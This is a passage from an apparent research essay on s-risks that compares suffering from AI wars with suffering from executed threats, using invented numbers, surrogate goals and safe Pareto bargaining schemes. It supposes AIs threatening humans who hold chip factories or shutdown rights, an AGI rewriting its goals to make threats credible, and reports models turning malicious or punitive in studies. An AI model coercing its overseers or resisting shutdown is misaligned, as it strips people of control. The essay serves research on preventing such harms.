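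A threat can also lead to suffering when it works. If a compassionate side gives in, it hands resources to a ruthless one, which may use them to run miserable workers. Any suffering the compassionate side would have relieved with those resources also continues.

It is therefore plausible that some threats would fail and that threateners would carry out some of them. But most of these failures could start a war just as easily. Explanations of why states fight include false alarms, wrong guesses about a rival's resolve and incompatible commitments. These failures support the view that threats would cause more suffering only if they would lead to deliberate cruelty frequent or severe enough to outweigh the wars they caused. Threats and fighting could also occur together, since a side that has refused a threat has a reason to attack before its rival can carry it out.

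Better bargaining might also allow AIs to carry out threats without causing suffering. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes changes to how agents bargain that would leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, an AI could adopt a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what it already values. A rival could then carry out its threat in full without hurting anyone. DiGiovanni thinks AI systems will probably use such methods without outside help, but worries that hasty commitments by early AIs or their developers could rule them out.

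### How much threats would use

The 1% in Moorhouse and MacAskill's calculation is only illustrative, and fighting could use far more. Evenly matched rivals might spend half of a disputed prize on arms, and a war between galaxies might last for millions of years. If fighting used a thousand times as many resources as executed threats, the threats would cause more total suffering only if they caused over a thousand times as much per unit of resources.

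A side at war would also have other uses for its energy. Once the target has refused a demand, hurting the minds the target cares about doesn't stop its missiles. A system that was free to reconsider would probably stop early or never start. The danger comes from systems that have bound themselves to carry out their threats. If such a commitment had no end date, the suffering could continue after the war was over.

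A war that uses many resources does not have to cause much suffering. A side that used half its resources for weapons that cannot suffer could cause less suffering than one that used a millionth of its own for deliberate cruelty.

### Why fighting might still cause more

Extortion has more requirements than fighting. A side has to know what its rival cares about, make its demand understood, and convince the rival both that it will follow through and that giving in will prevent the harm. A missile can do damage without any of this, so two systems with no interest in suffering and no skill at coercion could still send billions of miserable agents into battle or cut off the power to a city.

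How often threats to cause suffering matter depends on how many AI systems care about suffering. Suppose that each of two rivals independently has a 10% chance of caring, and that a system that cares would never make such a threat. The chance that neither cares is then 81%, the chance that exactly one does is 18%, and the chance that both do is 1%. Extortion by threatening suffering would be possible only in the 18% case, where the system that doesn't care could threaten the one that does. Fighting could cause suffering in all three cases, and in the 81% case neither side would have a moral reason to limit it.

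An AI could also threaten humans with causing suffering, since most humans care about suffering even if the AI's main rival does not. It would have a reason to do so only while humans still controlled something it wanted, such as chip factories or the right to switch it off. Humans might still have such control during the first conflicts involving advanced AI, but probably not during a war between galaxies.

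The two kinds of suffering also differ in who has a reason to prevent them. DiGiovanni points out that an AI whose bargaining might fail and lead to deliberate suffering has an incentive to avoid that outcome, because every side ends up worse off. An AI that is indifferent to suffering has a similar incentive to avoid war. But once a war has started, it loses nothing if its repair agents are miserable, as long as they work well.

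### Suffering that is cheap to avoid

A side would not need to be very compassionate to prevent most accidental suffering if doing so took few resources. Suppose it could replace its miserable repair agents with equally capable ones that felt nothing, using an extra 0.1% of its resources. It would do so if it valued ending their misery more than keeping those resources.

Forethought's essay argues that if improving the welfare of digital minds takes few resources, the minority who care about it could improve it considerably by bargaining with everyone else. This might work even if the minority is small. Suppose it controls 1% of a civilisation's resources and the others would each lose 0.1% of theirs by using painless designs. Together the others would lose 0.099% of all resources, so the minority could fully compensate them with about a tenth of what it has.

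Deliberate suffering is harder to prevent than accidental suffering because the opponent decides what to demand in exchange for stopping. If the opponent knows how much its target would give up to prevent the suffering, it can demand nearly that much. The target can redesign its own workers, but not the minds that its opponent has created as victims. If the target makes one threat harmless, the opponent can look for another. Giving in once may also lead to more demands, whereas using resources to fix an accidental harm gives nobody a reason to make it worse.

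This is a good argument, but accidental suffering may not be so easy to avoid. A side first has to know which of its processes suffer, and researchers cannot agree on this for today's language models. A side with only slight concern might not spend years on research to find out. Avoiding suffering could also be a military disadvantage, because a design that is 0.1% slower might lose a battle between otherwise equally matched sides.

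Each side also controls only its own army. A compassionate side could pay an indifferent rival to switch to painless designs, but, as with supply routes through cities, the rival might then create more suffering to be paid again. Suffering would then be a means of extortion as well as a byproduct of war, and avoiding it would take substantial resources.

Concern for suffering would therefore tend to reduce byproduct suffering but give extortionists more targets. If each rival's chance of caring about suffering rose from 10% to 50%, the chance that neither cared would fall from 81% to 25%, but the chance that exactly one did would rise from 18% to 50%. If it rose to 90%, those chances would be 1% and 18%. Threats of suffering are thus most dangerous when compassion is common but far from universal. If nearly all powerful systems are indifferent, such threats will rarely have a target, and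 fighting could cause more suffering than executed threats even if it did much less harm per unit of resources.

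## An estimate with numbers, and what it implies for prevention

Four quantities determine whether fighting or executed threats would cause more suffering:

- *w* is the expected share of all resources engaged in war, including the hardware and land that support populations under attack.
- *s* is the fraction of those resources running processes that suffer at ordinary intensity.
- *t* is the expected share of all resources that go into carrying out threats.
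- *k* is the intensity of the suffering from executed threats, relative to ordinary suffering.

If there is a 20% chance of a war that takes half of all resources, and otherwise no war, the expected share of resources taken by war, *w*, is 0.1. Byproduct suffering is *w* × *s*, and suffering from executed threats is *t* × *k*. A total of 1 would mean that all resources were running processes that suffered at ordinary intensity.

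### Three illustrative cases

The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | *w* | *s* | *t* | *k* | Fighting (*ws*) | Threats (*tk*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Strong defence | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Rare threats | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

In the balanced case, war takes 100,000 times as many resources as executed threats, but only 1% of those resources run anything that suffers, and the victims of threats suffer 1,000 times as intensely. If strong defence reduces the resources engaged in war to a thousandth of the total, threats cause 100 times as much suffering as fighting. If threats are instead a thousand times rarer than in the balanced case, fighting causes 1,000 times as much suffering as threats. We don't know enough about future AI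 systems to rule out any of these three cases.

The fighting column also includes suffering that would have occurred without the war. If a fraction *p* of the same resources would have run suffering processes in peacetime, the fighting adds *w*(*s* − *p*). In the balanced case, a *p* of 0.004 lowers the fighting total from 0.001 to 0.0006. A *p* of 0.02 lowers it to −0.001, which means the fighting would prevent as much suffering as the executed threats caused. If the resources would have relieved suffering in peacetime, *p* is negative, and a *p* of −0.01 doubles the total to 0.002. Executed threats need the same correction, but subtracting 0.02 from 1,000 makes no practical difference.

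A negative total would not make the war a good thing, because it leaves out the lives and happiness that the war destroys.

### How much the inputs can tell us

The evidence for *w* is the best of the four, but still thin. It comes from models of arms races and from human military spending, and neither shows how likely AI systems are to fight. The value of *s* depends on unresolved disputes about consciousness. Human threats and some experiments with language models provide evidence about *t*, but neither gives a share of resources. People's reports of severe pain suggest that *k* could be large, but estimating it also requires a moral judgement about how much worse agony is than discomfort.

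Errors in the four inputs compound. Suppose each best guess has a typical error of a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent. The ratio of *ws* to *tk* then has a typical error of a factor of 100. Even if our best guess were that fighting and threats cause equal suffering, there would be about a one in three chance that one causes over 100 times as much as the other.

The expected outcome can also be the opposite of the most likely one. Suppose that, in the balanced case, there is a 90% chance that *k* is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 100,000. Fighting would then most likely cause 100 times as much suffering as threats. But the average value of *k* is about 10,000, so threats would cause ten times as much suffering as fighting in expectation. The lack of a known upper limit on *k* favours working on threats, since *w* and *s* cannot exceed 1. It also means the answer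 may depend on an intensity of suffering that nobody has ever observed.

A comparison this uncertain may be a poor guide to priorities. Baumann points out that research on s-risks lacks clear feedback to correct mistakes, and that people tend to overrate scenarios that come readily to mind. He thinks the examples in his typology might together account for only a small fraction of s-risks, in which case ranking two of them would matter less than it seems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* seeks work that would be useful in many scenarios, because no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely.

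Priorities also depend on how much of a problem extra work would solve. Suppose fighting would cause ten times as much suffering as threats, but a year of research would prevent a millionth of the suffering from fighting or a ten-thousandth of the suffering from threats. The year would then prevent ten times as much suffering if spent on threats. We can also have good reason to work on a problem without ranking it against others. Forethought's essay on moral compromise concludes that we should try hard to prevent executed threats, even at some sacrifice, because they could ruin the future according to most of the moral views it considers. That conclusion would hold even if fighting were worse.

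The formula is therefore too uncertain to show which source of suffering is larger. It is more useful for finding measures that would help regardless of which is larger, but to find them we also need to know how the two sources affect each other.

### Links between fighting and deliberate cruelty

Baumann associates war with sadism, tribalism and retribution, which could all lead to more deliberate cruelty. Conversely, one side can start a war by carrying out a threat. Partly because of such links, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* guesses that a world with all four of the factors it discusses would be more than four times as bad as a world with one.

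Suppose that sides carry out threats only during wars, using a hundred-thousandth of their war resources. If *w* is 0.1, *t* is then 10<sup>−6</sup>, as in the balanced case. Halving the amount of war would also halve the suffering from executed threats, so it would prevent twice as much suffering as one would estimate from the fighting column alone.

This link would also change the strong-defence case. If *w* fell from 0.1 to 0.001, *t* would fall to 10<sup>−8</sup>, and fighting and threats would still cause equal suffering. But strong defence might instead encourage threats, since a side that cannot conquer its rival may try to extort it. Defences protect the target's territory, but an extortionist can create victims on its own hardware, out of the target's reach.

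Some of the links Baumann describes depend on human psychology. Fear, grief and hatred may make soldiers crueller. An AI whose program stays the same throughout a war cannot change in this way, although one that keeps learning might. Tribalism seems the least likely to carry over to AIs, since copies of an AI can cooperate because they share goals, without hating outsiders.

Sadism might also emerge when an AI is trained to have related traits. According to *What is malevolence?*, sadistic people also tend to be vengeful and spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda suggests that language models likewise learn *personas*, or bundles of traits that occur together in their training text, so strengthening one trait may bring out the others. Some models have become malicious after being trained only on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Training a military AI to be ruthless might therefore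 also make it cruel, though this is a guess based on experiments with chatbots.

The evidence on retribution comes from games in which language models can cooperate with another player or exploit it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but only 4.5% after it had not. For Gemini 3 Flash, which the study classed as a "grudge-holder", the figures were 84% and 0.3%. These responses are mild and may be self-protection rather than revenge. They also vary greatly between models. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents that had been exploited refused to cooperate in 59 of 60 trials if they ran on a Mistral model, but in only two of 60 if they ran on GPT-5.5.

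*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models in a game where players could punish each other. People sometimes punish generous players in such games, apparently in retaliation for punishment they have received. Some of the models also punished the most generous players, but they did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The first-round punishment counts against assuming that AI systems would share the human desire for revenge, but it is hardly reassuring, since the models had no apparent reason for it.

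The strategic links are more likely to hold, because they require no emotions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AGI might change its own goals to bargain, make threats or resist blackmail more effectively. A system that truly wanted revenge could easily make its threats believable. War would give an AGI a strong reason to adopt this goal, and it might keep it after the war. Carrying out a threat could also start a war between unemotional systems, because the victim might attack to prevent further harm.

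### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals draw threats away from what an agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from the local market. Bob can prepare by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

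A compassionate AI could do something similar. If its rival might use a star's energy to torture digital minds, the AI could come to care equally about the rival wasting that energy on empty space. The rival would still use the same resources to carry out its threat, so *t* would not change, but *k* would fall to zero.

The idea has several known difficulties:

- **Extortion still works.** The agent gives in as often as before, so a ruthless rival can still take its resources.
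- **The rival has to prefer the new target.** Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that a rival may have private information that makes the original threat more attractive. The agent can make the surrogate goal easier to threaten, but then it will lose more to extortion.
- **The rival has to believe in the surrogate goal.** Rivals learn what an agent values partly by watching what it does, but the agent should not waste resources pursuing a goal that exists only to attract threats. If rivals could inspect its software, they would not need to rely on its behaviour.
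- **Several agents may care about the same thing.** Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines relatives who each adopt a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill one of them still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to a surrogate goal affects only one person. The same problem would arise if many AI systems cared about suffering, because a single threat of torture could put pressure on them all.

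DiGiovanni says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule them out by accident. For example, if they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens a restaurant owner to make him buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread rumours about him, and the other is to burn the company's own money. Instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did having the model detect a threat to burn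 money, translate it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a separate conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The translation method changed the models' choices in these by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for further training. These results are encouraging for models that are now more than two years old. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers did not test whether a threatener would switch to the surrogate goal. If the target can also fight back, or if a threat affects a third party, as would be normal in a war, it is often unclear what the equivalent threat or response would be.

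Even a perfect surrogate goal would not protect anyone in a battle. An attacker that wants to destroy a factory has no reason to attack a substitute that its rival merely dislikes losing, so the factory's workers would suffer as much as before.

### Bargaining that replaces the fight

Other agreements could reduce the fighting itself. DiGiovanni describes *simulated conflict*, in which two AIs bargain as they otherwise would but, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This would spare the populations caught between them. But a very detailed simulation might contain combatants who suffer, so the sides would have to agree on a coarse one.

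They might also agree to give up only their worst weapons. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if its demand isn't met. They could agree that, if their demands clash, both will try to take over without using such devices. This would prevent the worst outcome but still leave them fighting.

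Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how two sides can make conflict less damaging even if they disagree about who would win. They use the game of Chicken, in which each player chooses to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Each may expect the other to swerve, so they may never agree on a fixed division. Instead, they can write their choices on paper and commit to these results:

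| Written choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same strategic reasons to dare or swerve as before. The extra value comes from an option for the second player to concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this alone, but a binding agreement to share the 8 makes it worthwhile. If both write "dare", they can draw lots between a real collision and both swerving. The collision needs a probability of only 5/12 to give each player the new payoff of −2, because 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. If the collision represents a war, the agreement cuts the probability of war when both sides dare from 100% to about 42%, which would benefit bystanders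 even if neither player cared about them.

Another scheme can avoid the collision entirely. The players always take the outcome with the highest total payoff, then make payments so that each gets what the written choices would have given it. Anything left over goes to an outsider who paid the players in advance for the right to it. This works in almost any game where the total payoff is not fixed, but two AIs that together controlled everything might have no outsider to sell to.

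Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several of these methods, though not the sale to an outsider, on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made improvements available much more often but also tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use. Two AIs could therefore avoid a war over resources but still disagree about how to divide what they saved by not fighting.

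### Which measures would help

Suppose that surrogate goals made 90% of executed threats harmless, that designs incapable of suffering reduced *s* by 90%, and that better bargaining prevented half of all war and half of all executed threats. Excluding the peace baseline, each measure would prevent the following share of the total suffering from fighting and threats.

| Case | Surrogate goals | Processes that cannot suffer | Better bargaining |
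|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Strong defence | 89% | 0.9% | 50% |
| Rare threats | 0.09% | 90% | 50% |

Better bargaining is the safest choice if we don't know which case we are in, because the other two measures are each very effective in one case and nearly useless in another. But the percentages for bargaining are assumptions, and better bargaining may be harder to achieve than the other two. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group's very limited capacity is holding back its work on agreements that make conflict less damaging. With so few people working on this, a few more researchers might make a large difference.

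A high peace baseline would weaken the case for bargaining. If *p* were 0.02 in the balanced case, preventing half the war would add 0.0005 to total suffering, because the resources would go to peaceful uses that contained more suffering than the war. Preventing half of the executed threats would remove 0.0005, so the net effect would be zero.

Designs that cannot suffer would avoid this problem if both sides also used them in peacetime, because they would then reduce *p* as well as *s*. They would not protect people, animals or existing digital minds. But a side can adopt them for its own workers long before a war begins, without convincing a rival of anything.
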